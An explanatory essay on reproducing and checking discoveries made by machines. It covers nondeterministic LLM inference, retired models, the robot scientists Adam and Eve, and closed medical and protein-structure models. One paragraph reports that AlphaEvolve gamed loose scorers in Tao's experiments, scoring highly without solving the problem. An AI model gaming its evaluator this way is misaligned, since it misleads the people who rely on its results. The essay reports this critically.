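# Reproducibility and transparency of discoveries made by machines

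## What it means to repeat or check a finding made by a machine

Reproducibility is the requirement that other people can follow the steps behind a scientific finding and reach the same conclusion. Experimenters have expected this of one another since the seventeenth century, but it has become harder to achieve now that machines do part of the work. A robot may choose and run the next experiment. A neural network may pick one promising molecule out of millions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may write the analysis code, read the output and draft the conclusion. Outsiders then have to decide whether to believe the result, even though the people reporting it may not know how the machine reached it.

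The main purpose of repeating a result is to catch errors, but it also lets others use the result and helps its discoverer get credit, as a dispute in the 1660s showed. Christiaan Huygens built an air pump in the Netherlands and reported that water stayed suspended in a glass jar inside it. Robert Boyle and Robert Hooke could not reproduce this with their own pumps in England. Nobody there would accept the claim, or Huygens's competence with a pump, until he crossed the Channel in 1663 and Hooke produced the effect under his guidance. Before that visit, the English could neither rule out a mistake nor use the effect in their own work. After it, the Royal Society elected Huygens a member.

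*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes science as an implicit economy in which researchers invest effort in exchange for reputation and credit for being first. It argues that as the cost of producing hypotheses approaches zero, the money and equipment for testing them become the scarce resource. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), Oak Ridge National Laboratory's roadmap for automated science, puts it more bluntly: "Producing a candidate discovery is no longer the hard part. Verifying it is."

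### Rerun, reproduce, replicate, check

The vocabulary is inconsistent, and some fields use "reproducible" and "replicable" with opposite meanings. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen surveyed the published definitions and proposed his own. Under his definition, a result is reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions from an experiment by working from the documentation that the original team shared. *PRIMAD-LID* (2026), a framework for computational work, builds on this definition.

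In the definition of reproducibility, the word "independent" excludes a team repeating its own experiment, which Gundersen calls repeatability. The word "documentation" makes reproducibility depend on which records are available, so the same experiment can be reproducible for someone who has the code but not for someone who has only the article.

Suppose a team trains a program on galaxy images and concludes that colliding galaxies form stars faster. *Rerunning* the work means executing the same code on the same images to see whether the same output appears. *Reproducing* it means reaching the same conclusion as an independent party, using what the team documented. *Replicating* it means testing the claim with new data, perhaps from another telescope. Gundersen treats replication as a form of reproduction, but the distinction is useful because a replication might expose a flaw in the original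 images that repeated reproductions using those images can miss.

To *check* a result is to establish that it is right without repeating the process that found it. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying, without knowing how the program found the factors. Mathematics especially needs this fourth term. In a later essay, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, Gundersen holds that reproducibility has no meaning outside empirical studies. On that view, reproducibility hardly applies to theorems.

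Gundersen distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility by how closely a second result matches the first. In a study of a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, the result is outcome reproducible if the second team's program gives every photograph the same label as the original did. If some labels differ but the same algorithm still does better on the same statistical test, the result is analysis reproducible. If the second team uses a different test and still reaches the same conclusion, it is interpretation reproducible. Interpretation reproducibility supports the broadest claim because the conclusion has held up under more changes.

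Sharing more of a study therefore makes it easier to reproduce, but makes a successful reproduction weaker evidence about the world. Gundersen says that running the same program on the same hardware means only that someone else pushes the button, and has little if any value. That seems too harsh when a machine did the work, because a rerun at least establishes that the reported process produced the reported output. For a long automated analysis, that is worth knowing before anyone spends money on a replication.

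### Missing materials

Outsiders may fail to repeat or check a machine's finding for largely unrelated reasons. The original team may withhold the code, the data or the model. Even when all of these are available, running the process again may give a different result. In other cases the process repeats exactly, but nobody can understand how it works.

Gundersen sorts reproduction attempts by whether the second team has only a written description, the description with code, the description with data, or all three. A description alone is a weak basis for reproducing complicated work. He cites a group that tried to reproduce the results of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, and found several necessary details missing from the first paper. Another group found that implementations of nominally the same algorithm gave significantly different results. Gundersen calls written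 language a poor replacement for code because prose is imprecise and journals limit its length.

Code is also an incomplete record, because its results can depend on the operating system, software libraries and chips it runs on. Gundersen warns that these can change the outcome enough to support opposite conclusions. He and two colleagues counted up to 42 types of choice in a machine-learning study that could each make it irreproducible if left unrecorded. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) similarly argues that what outsiders can learn about a language model limits what a study that relies on it can conclude, and that researchers often don't examine or document their choice of model.

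### Why the same prompt gives different text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software deliberately draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. Users who want the same output again can fix the seed, the number that determines all the random draws, so that the draws repeat. They can also set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token every time. In theory, either method should make the output repeat exactly.

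Even at temperature zero, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

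The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits for each number it stores. Double precision, the usual format for scientific work, keeps about sixteen, and near 10^16 the numbers it can store are 2 apart, so 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16. As a result, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while the same numbers combined in a different order, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1, give 1. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a much coarser format that keeps two or three digits.

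Rounding alone would not make results differ between runs if the additions always came in the same order. In language models, the order can change because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions to suit the size of the batch. A popular explanation is instead that the parts of a graphics processor (GPU) work simultaneously and finish in an unpredictable order. He's group showed that this is mostly wrong for language models, since multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives bit-for-bit identical results.

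One user's request can change the last digits of another user's result if both reach the GPU at the same moment. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate the mechanism with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the row arrives alone, the GPU splits it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When it arrives with three other rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right. If the numbers are 10^16, 1, −10^16 and 1, the split sum is 0 and the left-to-right sum is 1, while the true answer is 2.

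Differences in the last digits usually don't change which token the model picks, because the most probable token is well ahead of the second. They can change it when the two are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap at 2.6 million positions and found that at about 1% of them the most probable token was at most about 10% more probable than the second. A single changed token can alter the rest of the output, because the model conditions everything that follows on it.

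Longer outputs are less likely to repeat exactly. If each token independently has a probability p of changing, an output of L tokens repeats exactly with probability (1 − p)^L. With p at 0.01%, a 1,000-token answer repeats about 90% of the time, a 10,000-token answer about 37%, and a 100,000-token answer almost never. Cooper and colleagues used this formula, with p estimated from their measurements, to predict how many problems would diverge. The median prediction was 1.5 times what they observed, so the formula somewhat overestimates divergence but is roughly right.

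The effect changes scores as well as wording. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan and colleagues varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size, always at temperature zero. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems changed by up to 9%. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues varied only how busy the server was, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

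### What determinism costs

He's group fixed the problem by rewriting the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but generating them was slower. A test job that took 26 seconds by default took 55 in the first deterministic version and 42 after some tuning. Later that month, the developers of the serving software SGLang reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, as they reported in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

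The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond and colleagues added one request that needed deterministic output to ten that did not. Throughput fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slow routines. They instead propose generating text the fast way, periodically checking it against a deterministic computation, and rolling back when the two disagree. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant routines. Their system keeps the fast routines and pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the software does not need to change the order of operations. It ran 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant mode.

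The newest methods are much faster. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in a fixed order, and that the batch affects the result mainly by changing which routine runs. By fixing the few values that control this choice, they served two open models at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes in existing software. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic, batch-invariant routines into both the training and the serving of its model, with minimal overhead. These teams measured different workloads, so their figures are not directly comparable, but in about fourteen months the loss of speed has fallen from roughly half to a few percent in good cases.

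The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues holds only for the same weights, hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs. An outsider who tries to repeat a finding two years later will probably have different chips. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of the problems produced different text on at least one pair of generations. Their remedy makes every chip add numbers in the same order in the network's largest calculations. It removed the divergence in eleven of twelve combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem still differed by a single tied token, but the final answer was the same.

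Some of the variation had nothing to do with arithmetic. One model's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so a test that ran past midnight sent different prompts on different machines, and up to 37.6% of the outputs diverged for that reason alone.

A rerun that produces different text fails only what Gundersen calls outcome reproducibility. A finding that rests on thousands of model answers may well hold even if a few of those answers change. A finding from one very long run is less secure, because that run may never happen again.

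### Models that change or disappear

Deterministic arithmetic helps only while the model is available. Many researchers use closed models, which a company serves over the internet without releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Researchers therefore can't keep a copy of a closed model, as they could with an old statistics package. Once OpenAI shuts down a model, for example, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software developers cope with these shutdowns, reports that OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and four other models to shut down on 23 October 2026. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, on 60 to 114 days' notice.

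Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 5,242 biomedical papers whose abstracts name a specific language model, with 8,931 mentions in total. In 42% of the mentions, the company had retired the model by the time of publication or would do so within two years. Only about 3% of mentions were of models already retired at publication, so most of the affected studies could be rerun when they came out but not two years later. The share was higher for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was retired before a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared. The count leaves out papers that name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude" without a version, which nobody could rerun faithfully even at publication.

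The time available to rerun an experiment on a model is sometimes shorter than peer review. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) studied fifteen models between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and by 17 August ten of them were no longer available. The researchers had earlier reported that certain families of models failed their test, but on review they could no longer tell whether the model, the provider or a timeout had caused the failures. Because they saved the raw outputs, others can still redo the analysis, although nobody can rerun the experiment.

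A model that stays on the list may also change. Wolfrath and colleagues point out that a company can update the weights or redirect requests without telling anyone, and such changes would not show up in their figures. They recommend that authors report the exact version and, if a result has to last, use a model with public weights and archive those weights with the paper. Archiving would keep the model available after it is retired, but would not make it easier to understand.

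### Weights are not an explanation

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes on the total, typically after replacing negative totals with zero. Training starts from random weights. The software shows the network an example, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this millions of times. Nobody writes down a rule, so whatever the network has learned exists only as the final values of the weights.

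A small example shows why a network's weights are hard to read. The network has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. One unit computes A = max(0, x + y), another computes B = max(0, x + y − 1), and the output is A − 2B. The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. This rule comes from how the weights combine, and no single weight contains it. Different weights can also produce the same behavior. For example, doubling the weights leading into A and halving the one leading out leaves the output unchanged. A patient reader can recover the rule from the half a dozen numbers in this network, but Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models that Xin and colleagues tested, has about 70 billion weights.

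An opaque model is a learned model whose computation is fully available as numbers but not as steps a person can follow. Gundersen contrasts such systems with the expert systems of the 1980s, in which people wrote the expertise out explicitly. A critic can identify the faulty line in an expert system or an ordinary derivation, but can download an opaque model in full, reproduce its output exactly, and still not know whether the prediction rests on chemistry or on a quirk of the training data. The remaining options are to probe the model from outside, study its internal activity, or find some way to judge the result independently of the model.

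### Results that anyone can check

For some results the last option is easy. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic scorer. The model proposes changes to a short program, the scorer runs the program and grades what it builds, and the best programs go into the next prompt. One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem.

The cap set problem concerns points with n coordinates, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic is done modulo 3, so that 3 counts as 0. Three distinct points lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every coordinate. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

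In two dimensions there are nine points, and {00, 01, 10, 11} is a cap set. Four points make four possible triples, so the verification is short:

- 00 + 01 + 10 = 11
- 00 + 01 + 11 = 12
- 00 + 10 + 11 = 21
- 01 + 10 + 11 = 22

None of these is 00, so no three of the points lie on a line. Adding the point 22 makes the set fail, because 00 + 11 + 22 = 33, which is 00 modulo 3.

The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points. The largest known cap set in it had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Checking this set works the same way as before, but with more points. For any two points, exactly one third point completes a line, so a laptop can go through all 130,816 pairs almost instantly and confirm that the third point is not in the set.

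Rerunning the search is harder. DeepMind released the cap set, the program that builds it and part of the search code, but not the language model or the distributed system that ran the search. The model's proposals were random, and its weights are as opaque as any other network's. The search therefore presents every obstacle described above, but none of them affects the claim that a 512-point cap set exists. Because FunSearch produces a program and not just a list of points, mathematicians can also read how the set is put together.

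The check proves that 512 is possible but doesn't settle whether 513 is. It also doesn't show how often the search would succeed if repeated. Computer-checked proofs extend the approach from single examples to general theorems, but a claim about a drug or a material can't be proved this way and still needs laboratory testing.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same loop to much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. It also arranged 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Anyone can verify both results with exact arithmetic.

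Later that year Terence Tao and three co-authors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it was very good at exploiting loose scorers. In one geometry problem, the scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed within a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made the distances indistinguishable and earned a high score without solving the problem. Tao and his co-authors had to work hard to write scorers that it could not exploit.

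## Adam, a robot that recorded every step of its yeast experiments

Unlike a cap set, which anyone can verify with arithmetic, a claim about what a gene does needs an experiment. The result then depends on many small decisions, such as which hypothesis to test, which chemicals to add and how to analyze the readings. In the 2000s Ross King and colleagues, mostly at Aberystwyth University in Wales, built Adam, a laboratory robot whose software made these decisions. They described Adam in *The Automation of Science* (2009) and published a record of its decisions in formal logic. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

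### How Adam chose and ran an experiment

Adam worked on baker's yeast. A yeast cell depends on a network of chemical reactions, and most of them need an enzyme, a protein that the cell builds from instructions in a gene. For some reactions, biologists believed that yeast had the enzyme but did not know which gene encoded it. King's group called these orphan enzymes and gave Adam the task of finding their genes.

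The software started from a model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. The team wrote the model in Prolog, a programming language built on logical facts and rules. A computer can use facts about which chemicals each enzyme converts, and what it turns them into, to work out whether a cell that lacks one enzyme can still make what it needs to grow.

The paper's *Supporting Online Material* describes how Adam formed a hypothesis from this model. The software listed the reactions with no known gene and worked out which of them the cell needs for normal growth. It looked up each enzyme's number in the standard enzyme classification and found genes in other organisms that encode an enzyme with the same number. It then searched for yeast genes with similar sequences and proposed that those genes do the same job.

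Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, which means inferring something that would, if true, explain an observation. A common ancestor and a shared function would explain why two genes have similar sequences. The inference can be wrong, so Adam had to test it.

The tests used yeast strains that each lack one gene. If the missing gene encodes the enzyme, adding a chemical from the same part of the network should affect that strain's growth differently from normal yeast's. Adam's software chose in-stock chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme. It then planned a plate of 96 small wells, with 24 for each of four combinations (normal or altered yeast, with or without the chemical). The plate consisted of six four-by-four blocks, and each combination appeared once in every row and column of a block. This kept local differences, such as a warmer edge of the plate, from favoring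 one combination.

Robot arms carried the plates between incubators and optical readers, which measured the cloudiness of each well at least every 30 minutes for up to five days. Cloudier wells hold more yeast. The software fitted a smooth growth curve to the readings and extracted quantities such as the maximum growth rate. It then trained decision trees, a simple form of machine learning, to tell the altered strain from normal yeast by how each responded to the chemical. To estimate whether the trees' accuracy could be luck, it shuffled the strain labels and counted how often the trees did at least as well.

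### One gene from start to finish

One of the enzymes, 2-aminoadipate:2-oxoglutarate aminotransferase, helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s and found in the 1960s that yeast has at least two versions, but they had not settled which genes encode them. The only gene in Adam's database with the right enzyme number came from the rat. The sequence search found three similar yeast genes: YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W.

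YER152C was the closest match and had no known function. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, show how Adam's software wrote such hypotheses. The hypothesis for this gene is written encodesORFtoEC('YER152C', '2.6.1.39'), where the second item is the enzyme's number. The software deduced from this statement and the metabolic model that lysine and two related chemicals should affect the growth of yeast without YER152C. Adam ran the experiments, and the decision trees distinguished the two strains with up to 74% accuracy. The estimated probability of doing that well by chance was 3.3%.

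That evidence is fairly weak, and it is indirect because it concerns growth, not the enzyme itself. The team therefore made and purified the protein from each of the three genes and tested in a tube whether it drives the reaction. All three proteins did. The team also built strains that lacked two of the genes. Yeast without YGL202W and YJL060W died. Removing both YGL202W and YER152C changed the response to the added chemical more than removing either alone, but removing both YJL060W and YER152C had about the same effect as removing YJL060W alone. The team concluded that YJL060W and YGL202W encode the enzyme and that YER152C "probably" does. These manual experiments checked Adam's conclusion with different methods, but they were not an independent reproduction because the people who built Adam ran them.

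Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Eighteen passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Five of those already had good support in the literature that was missing from Adam's incomplete database, and one was probably wrong. The team counts the other twelve as confirmed new findings. Only two of these, YER152C and YJL060W, also passed the direct enzyme test, so the other ten rest on growth measurements.

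Adam's software proposed that the gene BCY1 encodes an enzyme called glutaminase. This was probably a mistake, although it had some of the strongest statistical support among Adam's results. All eleven chemicals that should have affected growth did so, and the probability of this happening by chance was below 1 in 10,000. But BCY1 is known to help regulate other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include regulation, so the software could not propose that explanation, and the statistical test, which only addressed chance, could not rule it out. The team points out that the gene may do both jobs.

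### A record ten levels deep

To record all this, the team needed an ontology, which is a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations that can hold between them. They adapted a general ontology of scientific experiments to their robot and called the result LABORS. It organizes Adam's work into more than 10,000 "research units", nested inside one another, which connect 6,657,024 cloudiness readings to the hypotheses they bear on. For YER152C, one path through the record runs as follows:

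1. The investigation into automating science
2. The investigation into whether Adam can discover anything new
3. The study of genes for orphan enzymes
4. The study of this particular enzyme
5. The cycle of studies of YER152C
6. The study of YER152C
7. The first cycle of that study
8. The trial of lysine
9. The test of adding lysine
10. The first replicate, with 298 growth readings and 51 readings from the preparatory culture

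The description takes up 366 megabytes in Datalog, a logic language that a computer can query. The team published it online with a separate file for each of the 20 genes, and suggested treating the journal article as the human-friendly summary of this record.

A critic of the claim about YER152C can trace it to individual wells and see which rule produced the hypothesis and which experiments tested it. Researchers can also use the record to answer questions that nobody had in mind when Adam ran. In *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, King, Liakata and colleagues (2011) queried it to compare the growth of the 20 altered strains with that of normal yeast. Most of the altered strains grew slightly faster, which contradicted a standard type of metabolic model that assumes normal yeast already grows as fast as it can. Some of the data came from the preparatory cultures, which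 played no part in Adam's conclusions and which an ordinary paper would probably have left out. The team acknowledged that one example does not prove that formal records are useful in general.

### What the record leaves out

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call the claims of these early robots "auditable by construction", unlike those of most language-model agents. That is a fair description of Adam's reasoning, but less so of what happened in the laboratory. LABORS covers what its designers considered essential, such as the plate layout and the expected and actual results, but not the robot's individual movements. The software that controlled the equipment was closed source. Sparkes and colleagues concede that people notice flawed plastic plates, faulty instruments and misplaced plates more easily than the robot does. All the readings came from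 one machine, so they cannot show whether another laboratory's equipment or yeast stocks would give different growth curves.

Researchers made other decisions before the first logged experiment. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, helped build the metabolic model and designed the basic growth conditions. The team froze the gene database in October 2006 and corrected conflicts they noticed in the model by hand. A reader can inspect the finished model, but as BCY1 shows, it is much harder to notice that a whole class of facts is missing.

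Adam's record also needed maintenance. In May 2010 the team corrected the relation that links the research units, according to the index page *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*. A results page at Aberystwyth University directs requests for the supplementary information to Ross King at Manchester, but King's 2026 survey gives addresses in Cambridge and Gothenburg.

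### Eve and the cancer literature

King's group built a second robot, Eve, to screen candidate drugs, and later used it to test other people's findings. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, began with 12,260 papers on breast cancer. Text-mining software extracted 35,925 statements that a particular chemical affects a particular gene or protein. The team kept only statements about gene expression (how actively a cell uses a gene) whose gene appeared in computer models of breast cancer and whose chemical they could easily buy. They then selected the statements about cancer drugs and dietary supplements by hand, which left 74, or 0.2% of the total. These were far from a random sample, so the results are weak evidence of how much of the cancer literature is right.

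Two teams, working months apart in the same laboratory, used Eve to treat two standard lines of breast cancer cells with the drugs and measure the genes' activity. For 43 of the 74 statements, at least one team found a statistically significant change in at least one cell line. Roper and colleagues call these statements "repeatable", but the change did not have to go in the direction that the original paper reported. For example, resveratrol, a plant compound, was reported to raise the activity of the tumor-suppressing gene PTEN, but in Eve's experiments it lowered PTEN's activity in both cell lines. A drug with no effect could also meet this standard by chance. With two teams and two cell lines, there could be four tests per statement, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, such a drug would pass at least one of them about 19% of the time.

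The paper's stricter count, which includes only changes in the reported direction, is 22 statements, or 30%. Six held in the cell line that the original study used, four held in Eve's other cell line, and twelve came from studies that used neither. One statement, that the cancer drug vorinostat lowers the activity of the gene CCND1, is in both of the first two groups, so 21 different statements held, or 28%. The vorinostat statement is also the best supported, because both teams found the effect in both cell lines.

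The statements that failed may still be true. Cell lines change as laboratories grow them, and Eve's protocol differed from the original ones. Some of the original studies measured a protein, while Eve measured the activity of its gene, and the two do not always change together.

The work took about 18 months. Roper and colleagues estimate that testing all the remaining statements would take five years and about $10 million, or $278 per statement. They compare this with $52,574 per paper in a large project that repeated cancer studies by hand, although testing one drug's effect on one gene involves much less than repeating a paper's main results. Their data and code are available only on request, so outsiders have less direct access to them than to the record of Adam's experiments.

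### Why the domain had to be narrow

Each of Adam's hypotheses was that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme, and a growth experiment could test any of them. An earlier robot from King's group had used logic alone to generate hypotheses about a single pathway, but this method was too slow for the whole of yeast metabolism, so Adam's software searched for similar sequences instead. Eve could not follow the original protocols, because papers often describe them incompletely and text-mining software could not extract enough detail for a robot. The team therefore tested every statement in a standard way, so it could test only simple claims about a drug and a gene.

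King now says Adam's main limitation is its "narrow, highly structured biological domain". Extending the method to other fields would require writing their knowledge as explicit rules, and the work of doing that by hand held back the expert systems of the 1980s. King thinks language models can do this work by translating the scientific literature into logic, but would not rely on them alone because they are opaque and sometimes produce false facts and references. King proposes that separate software check the translated claims for contradictions and link each one to its evidence, with people or experiments resolving what the software cannot. An AI scientist would then publish two connected records of its work, one for people and one for machines, with human and machine contributions marked separately.

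King's claim that "certified scientific knowledge can now be generated at scale" in this way seems too strong. As King acknowledges elsewhere in the survey, formal checks can show that a claim is consistent with its premises, but not that it is true of nature. The BCY1 hypothesis was consistent with everything in Adam's model but was probably wrong.

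## A cancer-screening model and AlphaFold 3, published without their code

Google released much less about two of its best-known scientific models than King's group published about Adam's reasoning. In January 2020 its health researchers described in *Nature* a neural network that detects breast cancer, and in May 2024 its subsidiary Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Neither paper came with code that outsiders could run, and both drew organized protests from scientists. AlphaFold 3 has since become much easier to test, partly because most of its training data was already public.

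### The breast-screening model

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), Scott McKinney and colleagues tested their system on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States. They compared its results with radiologists' original decisions and used later diagnoses to check both. On the American images, the system's false alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. On the British images, the reductions were 1.2 and 2.7 points. A version trained only on British images still outperformed the American radiologists on American images, which suggested that the system would work in places not represented in its training data.

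The team released neither the training code nor the weights, so outsiders could not run the system on mammograms. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, October 2020). They thought the system was promising but argued that withholding so much turned a scientific publication into the "promotion of a closed technology".

McKinney's team had explained that the training code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware", and that its written methods were detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software. Haibe-Kains and colleagues found that the methods were not detailed enough. The system combined three networks, which assessed individual lesions, whole breasts and the complete case. Rebuilding them requires the hyperparameters, the settings that people choose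 before training. McKinney's paper omitted the learning rate, the schedule for changing it and the length of training for both the lesion and case networks. It also did not name the algorithm that adjusted the case network's weights or make clear how many images the breast network processed at a time.

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a bad choice can ruin the result. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its error is w², so the best value is 0. Each step subtracts the learning rate times the slope of the error, 2w, from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and closes in on 0. With a learning rate of 1, it alternates between −1 and 1 forever. At 1.1, it goes to −1.2, then 1.44, and the error keeps growing. Real networks don't behave this simply, but a team that has to guess the learning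 rate may need many expensive training runs. If all of them do badly, the team can't tell whether the original claim was wrong or it just guessed badly.

The paper also left out the settings for data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image so that it learns to ignore irrelevant differences. Haibe-Kains and colleagues note that these alterations can considerably affect performance.

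A complete list of settings would have helped, but it would not have replaced the code. Prose is imprecise, as Gundersen points out, and it also describes what the researchers meant the computer to do, which may differ from what the code made it do. If a mistake lets information from the test images reach the model during training, the written methods may still say that the test and training data were kept separate.

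### Google's reply

McKinney and six colleagues replied to Haibe-Kains and colleagues in the same issue. They conceded that settings were missing and published the hyperparameters and augmentation details in an addendum. They mostly kept their position on everything else, citing privacy, infrastructure and safety.

Privacy was a strong reason not to publish the images. Google did not own them, and the American hospital's ethics board had approved sharing its images with only one trusted party. The larger British dataset came from the OPTIMAM database, which other researchers can apply to use, and another group had already published results from it. The reply also warned that a trained network's weights can reveal something about the patients in its training data. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had suggested differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much any one person's data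 can influence a model. But developers normally have to apply these techniques during training, which often makes the model less accurate, so using them would have produced a different network from the one in the paper.

The code contains no patient data, so privacy does not explain why it was withheld. Privacy also does not rule out another proposed remedy, releasing the model's predictions and the correct answers without the images. A table with one row per woman, giving the system's score and whether she developed cancer, would have let outsiders recompute the error rates and check them at other thresholds. The reply did not take up this suggestion, although it was probably the easiest to carry out.

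McKinney's team pointed out that much of the system used software Google had already made public. The remaining code mainly loaded data and coordinated Google's computers, and the team considered it "of scant scientific value". This is a good reason to think outsiders could not have run the code, but a weaker reason to keep them from reading it. Data-loading code determines which images the network receives and in what form, so it is one of the first places to look for an error. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had proposed releasing the code with documentation even if it could not run elsewhere, along with small artificial examples showing how to process new data.

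McKinney's team gave a safety reason for not releasing a packaged version of the model that others could apply to their own images. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and the team feared that clinics might misuse an unapproved one. It also said that medical technology has to be a sustainable business. An unrestricted download does risk misuse, but Google could have let a few independent hospitals test the model under a research agreement. Researchers at New York University shared a mammography network, and an Australian team then tested it on mammograms from women screened in South Australia and retrained it on local images.

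### The 2026 follow-up

In March 2026, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues reported on an updated version of Google's system in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran it on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. It flagged 54.1% of the women who received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the reader, a difference within the margin the team had set in advance.

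This study replicates the 2020 paper's general claim in a new group of women, and the team excluded anyone whose images were used to train the system. But the researchers included Google employees and tested a newer model, so the study does not show whether an independent group would have found what McKinney's team found.

In a live trial at 12 London sites, the system then read new mammograms without influencing anyone's care. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, whereas the first human readers flagged only 3.8% and 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues had chosen the system's threshold using images from about 2016, and by the trial in late 2023 the X-ray machines, the readers' habits and the mix of patients had changed. In the study of past mammograms, the system had already flagged 10.9% of women on one newer type of machine and 6.3% on its predecessor. About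 two weeks into the trial, the team adjusted the threshold, and the rates at the two services fell to 6.7% and 10%. A hospital with its own copy of the model could test it this way on its own machines before relying on it.

A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren et al., 2026), tested the system as a replacement for one of the two human readers whom British screening requires. Teams that included the system did slightly better than all-human teams on images from Hologic machines and worse on images from Siemens machines, though the Siemens sample was small. Warren and colleagues disclosed that only 0.9% of the training images came from Siemens machines, which may explain the worse performance on those images.

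Outsiders still have to apply for the mammograms, which takes 2 to 12 weeks. But Warren and colleagues published the derived dataset behind their main findings, which is close to the remedy that McKinney's team did not adopt in 2020.

### AlphaFold 3 behind a website

AlphaFold 3 predicts the positions of atoms when proteins bind to DNA, to one another or to small molecules such as drugs. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, predicted the shapes of proteins. DeepMind released that program's code and weights, and biologists adapted them for purposes DeepMind had not pursued, including the design of new proteins.

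In May 2024 DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code and offered access through a website instead. Visitors could make ten predictions a day for non-commercial purposes only, and had to choose small molecules from a short list. The paper's supplement described the algorithms in pseudocode, a readable outline that a computer can't run.

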